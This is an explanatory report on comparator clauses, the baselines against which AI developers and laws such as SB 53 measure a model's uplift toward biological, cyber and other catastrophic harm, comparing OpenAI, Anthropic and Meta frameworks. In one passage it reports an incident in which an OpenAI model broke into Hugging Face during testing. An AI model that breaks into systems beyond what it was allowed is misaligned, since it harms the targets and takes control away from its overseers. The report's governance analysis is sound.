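# Comparator clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks and AI legislation

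## What a comparator clause is and what it decides

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on which abilities they treat as dangerous, and legislators have begun to write laws on the same subject. Many of these texts rely on a comparison, and the result can depend on what the model is compared with. Suppose a person with an undergraduate course in biology is trying to grow a dangerous bacterium, the culture keeps dying, and an AI model correctly explains why. In 2021 this person would probably have had to ask an experienced microbiologist, but suppose an ordinary web search now brings up the same explanation. The model's answer then fits two of the tiers of biological risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The lowest tier is for models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and the answer offers almost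 no advantage over today's search engines. The next tier up is for models that give such a person meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021, and a person with only those tools might have failed without the answer.

Both phrases are comparator clauses. A comparator clause is the wording in a policy or law that specifies what a developer or regulator must measure a model's contribution to harm against. The baseline is the resources the clause assumes a person has without the model, and the chance of success those resources give. Uplift is how much the model improves that person's ability to cause harm. A model's rating rests on many tests, but the result of any uplift test can't be interpreted without a baseline.

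### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. By June 2025, more than a dozen leading developers had published frameworks, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. These policies cover catastrophes, with lesser harms left to other rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

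A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a level, fixed in advance, at which keeping the existing protections would meaningfully increase risk. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have stronger protections in place before releasing the model.

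Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, watch for accounts that behave suspiciously, or limit the riskiest functions to people it has vetted. It also has to guard the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, because a thief who has the file can run the model without the developer's controls. These measures cost money, and some get in the way of legitimate biologists and security researchers, so a developer has good reason to care which side of a threshold its model falls on.

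OpenAI uses two levels of threshold. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. The Critical cybersecurity threshold contains no comparator. A model meets it if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding it, and a tester can check this by running the model alone. The biological thresholds mostly concern what a person can do with the model's help, so a tester has to know what the person could have done without it.

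Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 wording may not last. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Crossing a threshold is also limited evidence that someone could cause harm, because information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory or to dangerous materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes this point and advises treating the threshold mainly as a trigger for closer assessment or further safeguards.

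### The comparison in symbols

Let p0 be the chance that a given person succeeds with the baseline resources alone, and p1 the chance that the same person succeeds with the model added. The uplift is p1 − p0. Testers can try to estimate both numbers by experiment, but they cannot learn from an experiment which resources the baseline should include. The comparator clause specifies those resources and so defines p0.

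The choice of comparator can determine whether a company has to strengthen its safeguards. Suppose a novice, meaning someone with basic technical training but no specialist experience in the weapon concerned, succeeds 12% of the time with the model, 2% with the tools of 2021 and no model, and 11% with everything available today except this model. The model's uplift is ten percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only one point over today's. A company with a five-point threshold would have to strengthen its safeguards if the clause used the 2021 baseline, but could release the model as it is if the clause used today's.

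p1 can also change, because the model is added to the baseline. A person with the model and today's other tools may do slightly better than one with the model and the tools of 2021. When most of the help comes from the model, this difference is small and the outcome depends mainly on p0.

### What a clause can specify

Published comparator clauses vary widely in how much they specify. The most detailed ones state who the person is, what they have access to, and how much time they have.

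The person matters because p0 depends on skill. An expert may need no help with a well-known weapon, so even a very capable model may add little. Microsoft's thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum lists alongside those of five other companies, depend on the person's skill. Some assistance to a specialist with a doctorate working on a known threat counts as medium risk. Meaningful uplift on a known threat to someone with a general science education counts as high, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person counts as critical. OpenAI's High threshold for biological risk covers only novices.

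A comparator clause also sets the resources available in the baseline. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or tools", which is broad enough to cover a good deal of software. A clause can also give the person things that no model supplies, such as money. The baseline's date matters too. A clause that names a year freezes the baseline, while one that refers to whatever is currently available lets p0 rise whenever the available tools improve, including for reasons unrelated to the model under test.

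Whether the baseline includes other AI systems is a separate question from its date, though drafters often settle the two together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Microsoft includes models that anyone can download. Anthropic (2023) excluded other companies' language models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model for free, including it in the baseline can reduce the uplift from large to zero.

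Companies are least specific about how large the gap must be. The Frontier Model Forum found that every threshold it examined required "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers had to judge for themselves what those words meant. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes using numbers instead, by stating the absolute risk above a given baseline, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI.

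Setting a number of that kind also requires choosing between a difference and a ratio, a choice the adjectives leave unstated. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of causing a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. A tenfold increase sounds significant, but the difference is 0.0009 percentage points, far below the IAPS figure. If a dozen people made the attempt, however, the combined added risk would be just over 0.01 points, so even a numerical limit needs an assumption about how many people will try.

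Finally, a clause may count savings in cost and time as well as success. Suppose someone could do the job in three years with textbooks or six months with the model. If there is no deadline, p0 and p1 are both close to one and the uplift disappears, although the model has saved two and a half years. If the clause allows only one year, p0 drops to nearly zero and the uplift is almost total. Anthropic at one point set this limit of one year's work and assumed funding. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it instead asks whether the outcome was already possible at the same scale, for the same kind of actor and at the same cost.

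### Four jobs for the same device

Comparator clauses turn up at different points in the path from a possible danger to a company's or a court's decision about it.

- A clause can decide which risks a company tracks at all. OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other conditions, the outcome is out of reach "with existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI. Meta also asks for "net new" outcomes.
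- A clause can set the capability threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)". Counterfactual assistance is OpenAI's term for help that the person would not have had without the model.
- A clause can adjust the safeguards after a model has crossed a threshold. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system with weaker protections, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards", subject to conditions.
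- A clause can limit a legal definition. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, leaves out of "catastrophic risk" the risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" in much the same form.

The position of a clause affects what anyone learns about the model. If a generous baseline keeps a danger off the list of tracked risks, the framework doesn't require the company to test for it, and p1 may remain unknown. The same baseline at the threshold stage leaves a record, because the company tests the model and estimates the uplift before concluding that it is too small. An outsider can dispute that conclusion. At the safeguards stage, everyone already accepts that the capability is dangerous, and the argument is over how much protection is still worthwhile when similar help is available elsewhere. In a statute, the clause can determine whether the law's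 duties apply to the risk at all, whatever the company's own policy requires.

### Why have a comparator, and why people disagree about it

Without a comparator, a rule would look only at p1. It would cover libraries as well as AI models, because a determined reader of microbiology and chemistry textbooks has some chance of doing harm, and it would cover search engines and university courses too. Developers could not use it to distinguish a model that greatly increases what a novice can do from one that repeats the textbook. The Frontier Model Forum therefore reserves safety frameworks for risks where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines. The same knowledge also helps people find medicines, so a rule that ignored the baseline would restrict useful work and often prevent little harm.

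A comparison of this kind helped decide how Anthropic classified its model Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic accepted that the model gave out information related to catastrophic misuse, but judged that most of it did not significantly raise the risk compared with sources like search engines. Where the model sometimes went further, Anthropic judged it too unreliable to pose a significant danger yet. Claude 2 therefore stayed at the level that required only the safeguards the company already had.

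One objection is that the developer usually writes the clause, runs the tests and pays for the safeguards if the result is unfavourable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* raised this concern about the phrase "substantial increase" in Anthropic's first policy. It argued that reasonable people will disagree about what the phrase covers, and that a company that does not follow the spirit of its policy could exploit the ambiguity to avoid expensive measures. The argument applies just as well to the baseline. A company can get a low figure for uplift, without misreporting a test, by assuming a capable person with excellent tools. This is a good reason to settle the baseline in writing before the tests begin, but little reason to do without one.

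A harder disagreement is over which date the baseline should use. In the earlier example, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 11% to 12%. Perhaps nine earlier AI models each added one point to the 2% of 2021, and each passed a five-point test because its developer compared it with the world at the time of its release. After the tenth release, the novice is six times as likely to succeed as in 2021, but no company has crossed its threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this pattern "risk creep". With a baseline fixed in 2021, the fifth model would have reached the threshold.

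Fixing the baseline year also has a drawback, which grows over time. Sooner or later nearly every model, including weak and freely available ones, beats the tools of 2021 by a wide margin, and the clause can no longer be used to identify which releases increase the risk. A company that keeps the old baseline may also have to maintain heavy safeguards while less careful rivals supply the same help, so the public gets little protection. The Frontier Model Forum presents both sides and calls the right baseline an open question.

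The 2021 baseline shows how far the danger has grown, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile vaccines. The present-day baseline shows how much one more release adds, which is closer to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to publish. If a company reports only the second figure, its model can look safe even when the overall danger is high. To address this problem, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models mean that its own contribution is limited.

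## Search engines, textbooks and the tools of a named year

The most direct way to define a baseline is to list what the person already has. Anthropic first listed search engines and textbooks, and OpenAI later chose the tools available in 2021. Small words around the list, such as "unlimited", "existing" and "e.g.", can change p0 as much as the items do, even though both lists look concrete enough for a tester to collect the items. Search engines have also changed a good deal since the companies began writing these clauses.

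### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Claude 2 was at ASL-2. One way for a model to reach ASL-3, which required much stronger protections, was to substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm. Anthropic measured that increase against today's level of risk "that comes from e.g. access to search engines and textbooks".

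This baseline is a level of risk in the world rather than one person's chance of success. A model could raise that risk without changing anyone's chance of success, by making an attempt so much cheaper that twice as many people tried. Anthropic's definition covers this case because it counts models that increase risk by "lowering costs" as well as those that spread capabilities or enable new methods of attack.

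Defences affect the comparison too. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might later move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if biological or cyber defences improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. When information spreads, p0 rises and the model adds less. Better defences lower the chance of success both with and without the model. Suppose a novice succeeds 2% of the time with textbooks and 12% with the model, and a new vaccine then stops nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded. The success rates drop to 0.2% and 1.2%, so the uplift falls from ten percentage points to one, although the model gives the same help and still multiplies the novice's chance by six.

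The footnote also clarifies the word "today's". If a model can drop a level because information has spread, the baseline has to be the one that exists when Anthropic assesses the model. Without the footnote, "today's" could refer to September 2023, when Anthropic published the policy.

Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic used looser phrases. ASL-2 included models whose information does not significantly raise risk compared with "existing sources of knowledge such as search engines". The summary table compared ASL-3 models with "a non-LLM baseline of risk", an LLM being a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A colleague is an existing source of knowledge, but is neither a search engine nor a textbook. The non-LLM baseline is wider because it leaves out only language models. It includes a hired specialist, a contract laboratory and, read literally, AlphaFold (DeepMind's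 AI system for predicting protein shapes, released in 2021). But the footnote excludes "other advanced AI systems", which would rule out AlphaFold.

For a novice working on a known pathogen, including AlphaFold in the baseline makes little difference. Including the colleague matters far more, because if someone will answer laboratory questions, p0 may be close to p1 even when the model gives excellent advice. Anthropic called the table a brief visualization, so it is more natural to apply the fuller definition, which lists search engines and textbooks. An assessor could still add the colleague, since that definition introduces its list with "e.g."

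### OpenAI's move to 2021

OpenAI (2023) used nearly the same list three months later, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. A model was Low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if its information had "comparable utility to existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". OpenAI gave no date for "existing" and did not exclude language models, so a literal reader could already have counted ChatGPT as an existing resource.

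That comparison could not block a release. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models that rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, so High was the lowest rating that blocked release. A model could rate High by giving people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance", but OpenAI did not say what the assistance had to improve on.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, and with Low the comparison to textbooks and search engines. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, conceded that the two levels had little practical effect, since every new model was at least Low and people accepted the release of Medium ones, but argued that they had helped readers place models on a scale of danger. OpenAI also added a baseline to the biological High threshold, where it does affect releases. To reach High, a model now had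 to give novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

"Unlimited access" raises p0. A real novice might have no journal subscriptions or licences for specialist software, so a model that summarised paywalled papers would help a good deal. The person in OpenAI's baseline already has this access, so getting around a paywall does not count as uplift. It is less clear whether "unlimited" also applies to time. The natural reading covers only access, but the clause sets no deadline, and a novice with these resources can make a lot of progress given enough time.

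The word "tools", by contrast, excludes human experts from the baseline, so this novice has every database and manual but nobody to ask. A model that answers questions like a supervisor therefore provides a large uplift, whereas it might provide very little under Anthropic's "existing sources of knowledge". OpenAI seems to intend this, since its Frontier Governance Framework's examples for the tier that uses the 2021 clause include information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts".

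A 2021 baseline excludes chatbots, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It still includes some AI, such as AlphaFold and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that developers could already build on. Neither would help a novice much with a known pathogen, so at this threshold the baseline is close to having no AI.

But the 2021 baseline may also exclude later scientific papers. Suppose a journal publishes a much simpler method for a difficult laboratory step in 2024, and a model repeats it. The novice of 2021 did not have the paper, so repeating the method looks like counterfactual assistance, and OpenAI would be attributing progress in microbiology to its model. Anthropic's 2023 wording gives the opposite result, because the published method is part of the baseline. OpenAI could avoid the problem by treating papers as information rather than tools, but it would then need a separate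 rule for what the novice can read.

The 2021 clause in the High threshold is at least firm, because the year is part of the definition and a company that wanted to use a later one would have to rewrite the text. By contrast, Anthropic's list and the beta's list both came with an "e.g.", and OpenAI's separate "net new" criterion mentions 2021 only as an example.

### Two baselines in one set of tiers

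OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses search engines as a comparator again. Its Tier 1 for CBRN covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines. It also covers models that give minor uplift or lower barriers for experts, so it roughly merges the beta's Low and Medium levels. For Tier 2, OpenAI copied the 2021 clause from the High threshold almost word for word.

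In 2021 these two descriptions would have fitted together well, because a model with hardly any advantage over that year's search engines could give little meaningful help relative to that year's tools. Since then, the top of Tier 1 has been rising as search engines improve and more information becomes public, while the bottom of Tier 2 has stayed the same. More and more answers therefore fit both descriptions, including the advice about the dying culture at the start of this report.

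OpenAI gives no explicit rule for the overlap, but it describes its ratings as holistic judgements and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, which would favour Tier 2. The overlap no longer matters for its strongest models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol High for biological and chemical capabilities. The overlap matters more for small, cheap models, which may add little to what a current search page offers but still far exceed the tools of 2021.

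OpenAI gives examples beside each tier's description. One example for Tier 2 is information that a non-specialist would have difficulty getting "via open internet or manuals", with no year specified. A tester who works from this example will compare the model with today's internet, so the 2021 clause next to it will have no effect. The description should take priority because it states the condition and the examples only illustrate it, but OpenAI does not say so.

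OpenAI did not name a year for cybersecurity. Its lowest tier, Tier 1, covers assistance "equivalent to publicly available resources and/or" material technical help to attackers who use known methods. Because of the "and/or", a model can be much more helpful than public resources and stay in Tier 1. The next tier depends on whether the model removes "existing bottlenecks", presumably those that exist at the time of the assessment.

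### What counts as a search engine

In 2021 a search engine mostly returned a list of pages. The user had to choose which ones to open, read them, notice where they disagreed and work out which was right. This work is much of the difficulty for a novice. Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and Google began putting AI-written summaries above its results for American users in May 2024. Search engines with these features do some of the reading and combining for the user.

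Anthropic's term "search engines" was therefore ambiguous from the day the policy appeared, at least for people who used Bing. The non-LLM baseline and the footnote indicate that Anthropic meant search without the chatbot. Tier 1 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such exclusion. OpenAI wrote it when AI answers were already common, so on an ordinary reading, the search engine in Tier 1 includes them.

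If so, a model's advantage over search shrinks whenever a search company installs a better model. A company that ran its search engine and its chatbot on the same model would be comparing the model with itself, and would find no advantage no matter how dangerous the model was.

The effect probably varies with the question. When someone asks openly about a weapon, the AI summary may contain only a refusal or not appear, leaving the user with the old list of links. A question about why a culture keeps dying looks like any other student's question. Search pages have therefore probably improved most on questions that look innocent, which include many that a novice would need to ask.

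Excluding every language model would also cause problems. Google has used a language model called BERT to interpret queries since 2019, so a search engine without one would be worse than the one people had in 2021. Chatbots have also written many of the pages that a search now finds, and switching off AI summaries does not remove them. A drafter could specify a search engine that returns links and writes no answers, and accept that some of the linked pages are machine-written. OpenAI's fixed year settles the definition for Tier 2, but experiments with internet-only groups can only approximate the web of 2021.

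### Later years: 2023 and 2024

Anthropic has since dropped its list. In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no baseline for comparison. The threshold for novel weapons, which could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, has a baseline in a footnote.

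A model meets Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote to "otherwise", Anthropic gives the example of a world where nobody has anything better than "the best AI models as of 2023". In other footnotes, it says the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and puts the number of specialists in the hundreds.

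To apply this, an assessor judges whether the team would still need the specialist if it had GPT-4 or Claude 2, and then whether it would need the specialist if it had the new model. The new model meets the threshold if the team needs the specialist in the first case but not in the second. Without the footnote, "otherwise" could mean the same team with last year's model, which would leave the threshold open to risk creep.

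The footnote sets the comparison at 2023, but Anthropic's main text describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. If the models of 2025 had already lowered that barrier, expertise might no longer be the main obstacle, and a very literal reader could conclude that the threshold no longer covered anything. The footnote makes this reading hard to defend, but the two phrases would fit together better if the main text also named the year.

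Anthropic and OpenAI use different years, 2023 and 2021, but the bigger difference is in what they hold fixed. OpenAI fixes the tools, which may include software, databases and equipment. Anthropic fixes only the AI models, so the team can use a laboratory method from a 2024 journal with or without the new model, and Anthropic does not attribute the method to the model.

The two extra years probably matter less. They add the first capable chatbots to the baseline, but Anthropic estimated in 2023 that Claude 2 and similar models posed no significant risk of catastrophe through misuse. If that was right, a team could rarely have used GPT-4 or Claude 2 in place of a world-leading specialist, and p0 is nearly the same for either year. The gap could be larger for novices, because even early chatbots explained basics well, but Anthropic does not apply the footnote to novices. The footnote's year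 is also only an example, so Anthropic could pick another without changing the threshold.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement uses the company's researchers in 2024 as its baseline, rather than a list of tools. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. They had chatbots and coding assistants by then, so the baseline includes some help from AI. A present-day baseline would be of little use because the researchers would already be working with AI all day, and each model would only be compared with the one before it.

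One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

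### Which wording is current

Anthropic has changed its text more often than OpenAI has. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold again that May, saying it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern". None of the changes it listed for version 3.4 in July changed that threshold.

OpenAI's clause naming 2021 was thirteen months old when the company repeated it in the Frontier Governance Framework. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August could still remove the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI wrote most of the framework in December 2023 and now considers it a poor fit for its newer systems. The clause is newer than most of the framework, since the December 2023 beta named no year.

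The reasons for the rewrite also have little to do with biology. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions two recent developments: an incident in which one of OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on another framework, for structured arguments about the risk of continuing a training run. That framework would cover how OpenAI trains its models, and could leave the comparison with a novice's other resources unchanged.

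OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities, so OpenAI was evidently still using both levels three months after announcing the rewrite. The 2021 clause was the only definition of biological High OpenAI had published since April 2025.

### Three test cases

Under all of these clauses, a model that repeats a paragraph from a textbook adds nothing. The clauses give different results for help that a person could in some sense have found elsewhere.

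Suppose a novice needs forty public facts scattered across journals, dissertations and equipment manuals in several fields. Finding them takes eight months with a search engine and a week with a model. Anthropic's 2023 policy is inconsistent on whether this help counts. Its summary table mentions information that "couldn't be found via a search engine", which excludes these facts because a search engine could find each of them. The main text refers to information that people cannot "easily" find in another way, which includes them because eight months of searching is not easy. Since the ASL-3 definition also counts lower costs, Anthropic would probably have had to count this help, provided that the model was reliable and the saving substantially raised the risk.

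Under OpenAI's 2021 clause, the novice has unlimited access to the tools for finding all forty facts. The model may still help, because the novice has to realise which facts are missing and throw out the wrong ones, and many people would give up in the third month. p0 is the chance that a person succeeds with the facts within reach, and it can be low even when every fact is public. People who argue that a model is harmless because everything it knows is on the internet overlook this. They could fairly reply that the attackers who worry governments are the ones who don't give up. For those attackers, p0 is higher and the model mostly saves time.

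The Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to addressing this case directly. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 is a model that aggregates public information "within distinct domains". The forty facts come from several fields and would be hard for a non-specialist to collect, so Tier 2 fits better. If they all came from one field, the example would suggest Tier 1, even though the model might save just as many months.

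The model's help is easier to count as uplift in laboratory troubleshooting. Suppose a procedure keeps failing because of the way a novice rinses the glassware. Experienced technicians know to check this, but no textbook or web page mentions it. Anthropic compares the model with search engines and textbooks, and OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Neither baseline contains the answer, so a model that reliably supplies it gives uplift under both. An assessor who used "existing sources of knowledge" as the baseline could object that any experienced technician knows the answer. But this assumes that the technician would help, and someone making a weapon has good reason not to ask.

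OpenAI has been inconsistent about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. The 2023 beta listed it as an example of Medium-level help to experts. In the Frontier Governance Framework, fixing "common failure modes" belongs to Tier 1, and information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting" belongs to Tier 2 if a non-specialist would have difficulty getting it elsewhere. Badly rinsed glassware may be a very common failure that nobody has written about, in which case advice on fixing it fits both tiers. That advice should count as Tier 2, because the baseline describes the novice's alternatives, and a novice would have difficulty finding unwritten advice elsewhere.

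OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists evaluations of troubleshooting, including one for virology, and a separate evaluation of biorisk knowledge. A good score on knowledge is weak evidence of uplift if the same facts are in a library, so the troubleshooting results are more useful for a clause that assumes unlimited access to a library. Under Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, by contrast, help with the glassware would not matter, since a team of recent PhD graduates would find the fault on their own.

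The clauses differ most in how they treat speed. Suppose any novice can find the necessary facts in forty hours with a search engine, and the model supplies the same facts in four. Under the 2021 clause this saving doesn't count, because there is no deadline and the novice succeeds equally often either way. Anthropic's 2023 definition includes lower costs, but only if they substantially increase the risk, and thirty-six hours is a small saving in a project that then needs months in a laboratory. OpenAI was more willing to count speed in its 2023 beta, where it explained the Medium level for CBRN partly by saying that models might let people learn critical information faster than existing resources do.

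The beta rated a model Medium for cybersecurity if it made attackers more productive on key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time. Speed deserves more weight in cybersecurity because an attacker can repeat the same operation against many targets. Someone who works ten times as fast can attack ten times as many companies, whereas someone who builds a single weapon saves the thirty-six hours only once. Time can still matter for a single weapon if the work is hard to hide. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists nuclear and radiological threats as an area for further research, including models that could significantly accelerate work on a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

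## "Uniquely enable" and "net new": clauses that ask whether the harm needs AI

Even when a list of tools fixes the baseline, an assessor must still judge how much the model adds to it. Some drafters try to avoid that judgement with a necessity test, which counts a harm only if it could not happen without the model, or without AI in general. A contribution test counts a harm if the model helps substantially, even if the attacker had other ways to cause it.

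A necessity test requires p0 to be close to zero, and a contribution test requires a large gap between p0 and p1. Suppose model A raises one group's chance of success from 0.1% to 12%, and model B raises another group's from 20% to 60%. Model A meets the necessity test because its group had almost no chance before, but model B does not because its group already had a one-in-five chance. A necessity test can therefore exclude the model that adds more danger, since model B adds more than three times as many percentage points as model A.

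The drafter of a necessity test also has to specify whether the assessor imagines removing one model or all AI. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and either model would be enough for an attack. If the assessor removes only one, the attack still happens, so neither model is necessary. If the assessor removes all AI, the attack fails. Meta has used both versions of the test.

### Meta's thresholds in 2025

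Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, it gives threat scenarios that describe how particular people might bring it about. In one, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill gains enough scientific and operational ability to carry out complex laboratory work.

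Meta used a necessity test to decide whether to stop development. It would stop developing a model rated Critical, meaning that the model "would uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios" and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Release depended on a contribution test. A model was High if it "provides significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" but "does not enable execution" of any, and Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. A model without significant uplift was Moderate, and Meta could release it.

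In its glossary, Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". It added that a model met the Critical threshold if a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model could meet the second test but not the first. For example, a tip about rinsing glassware might be the only thing a terrorist cell lacked. The attack would then not occur without the tip, but it would be odd to call the tip a controlling factor.

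The Center for AI Policy (2025), a US advocacy group, asked in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* what "uniquely" meant if another model, or a small group of human experts, could also enable the scenario. Under the glossary's definition, a model is not Critical if a rival's model could also enable the scenario, because the scenario could then occur without the first model. Whether the existence of experts also rules out a Critical rating depends on the scenario, since experts elsewhere make no difference to a low-skilled cell that cannot recruit them.

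The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have every ability a scenario required before it could cross a threshold, so help with one important step would not count. This is a fair criticism of the Critical threshold, because Meta investigated whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario only after finding that it had all of those abilities. But the High threshold covered a model that significantly improved performance on key tasks, and help with one important step could be enough for that.

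A Critical rating could also be temporary. Meta described each scenario as an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so other obstacles might remain after a model had enabled that scenario. Meta would pause development and look for those obstacles. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model could drop to High. Development could then resume, but Meta would still have to reduce the risk before releasing the model.

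### Whether High and Critical were really different

The difference between High and Critical disappears if an assessor can describe any improvement as something new. Biological attacks are possible without AI, as the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001 showed. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to prepare, and a model cuts this to $90,000. An attacker with $95,000 can now afford it, so the model has uniquely enabled an attack on that budget. The same reasoning applies to any saving of money or time, so every model that gives significant uplift would be Critical and none could be High.

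The best reply is that Meta writes the scenarios before it tests the model. The assessor must then judge whether the model enables a listed scenario, and can't invent an attacker with $95,000 to fit the result. Suppose the scenario is a low-skilled group completing complex laboratory work. A model that speeds up one step gives uplift, while a model that gets the group through the whole process enables the scenario, so High and Critical describe quite different models.

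This works less well when a scenario describes an improvement. In one of Meta's 2025 scenarios, a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a new biological agent. A model enables this scenario if it speeds up the work enough, so the necessity test becomes a contribution test. Meta also withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell how firmly each one fixes the attacker's skill and budget.

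### The 2026 version

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document in April 2026. The table compares the two.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
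| Measure at Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives "significant uplift" but does not enable a scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| Measure at High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate ("Moderate or lower" in 2026) | No significant uplift | Could not substantially contribute |
| "Uniquely enabling" | An essential controlling factor; the scenario would not occur without this particular model | An essential controlling factor |
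| "Substantially contribute" | Not defined | The model is "a material factor in a given outcome" |

Meta says in its change log that "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both High and Critical. This is a little misleading for High, where the 2025 table already used significant uplift. The new High wording still differs from the old, because uplift is a comparison with what people can do without the model, whereas a model can be a material factor in an attack even if the attackers had a good substitute.

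Meta also changed "would" to "could" in the table, so an assessor no longer has to conclude that the model would enable a scenario, only that it could. However, Meta kept "would uniquely enable" in the explanation below the table.

A model can reach the new Critical threshold in two ways. The first, "substantially contribute", concerns dangers that arise while Meta is still developing the model, for example during training. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta mentions theft of the model's weights, internal use and the model acting on its own. Theft makes the boundary with High unclear. If a model could substantially help attackers after release, it could also help a thief who stole it beforehand, so a strict reader could rate every High model Critical. Meta could reply that theft has to be likely enough to matter, and that good security keeps it unlikely.

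The other route keeps "uniquely enable", but a model that uniquely enables a scenario also contributes to it substantially, so it is now at least High anyway. Passing the necessity test raises the model to Critical only when Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta then needs safeguards to continue developing the model as well as to release it. Meta explains that such a model would need access restrictions that are incompatible with normal development, which requires a larger team to work with it.

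Meta deleted the sentence about "this particular model" from its glossary definition of "uniquely enabling", so a rival's equally capable model no longer automatically rules out a Critical rating. An assessor could still argue that a model with a perfect substitute is not "essential".

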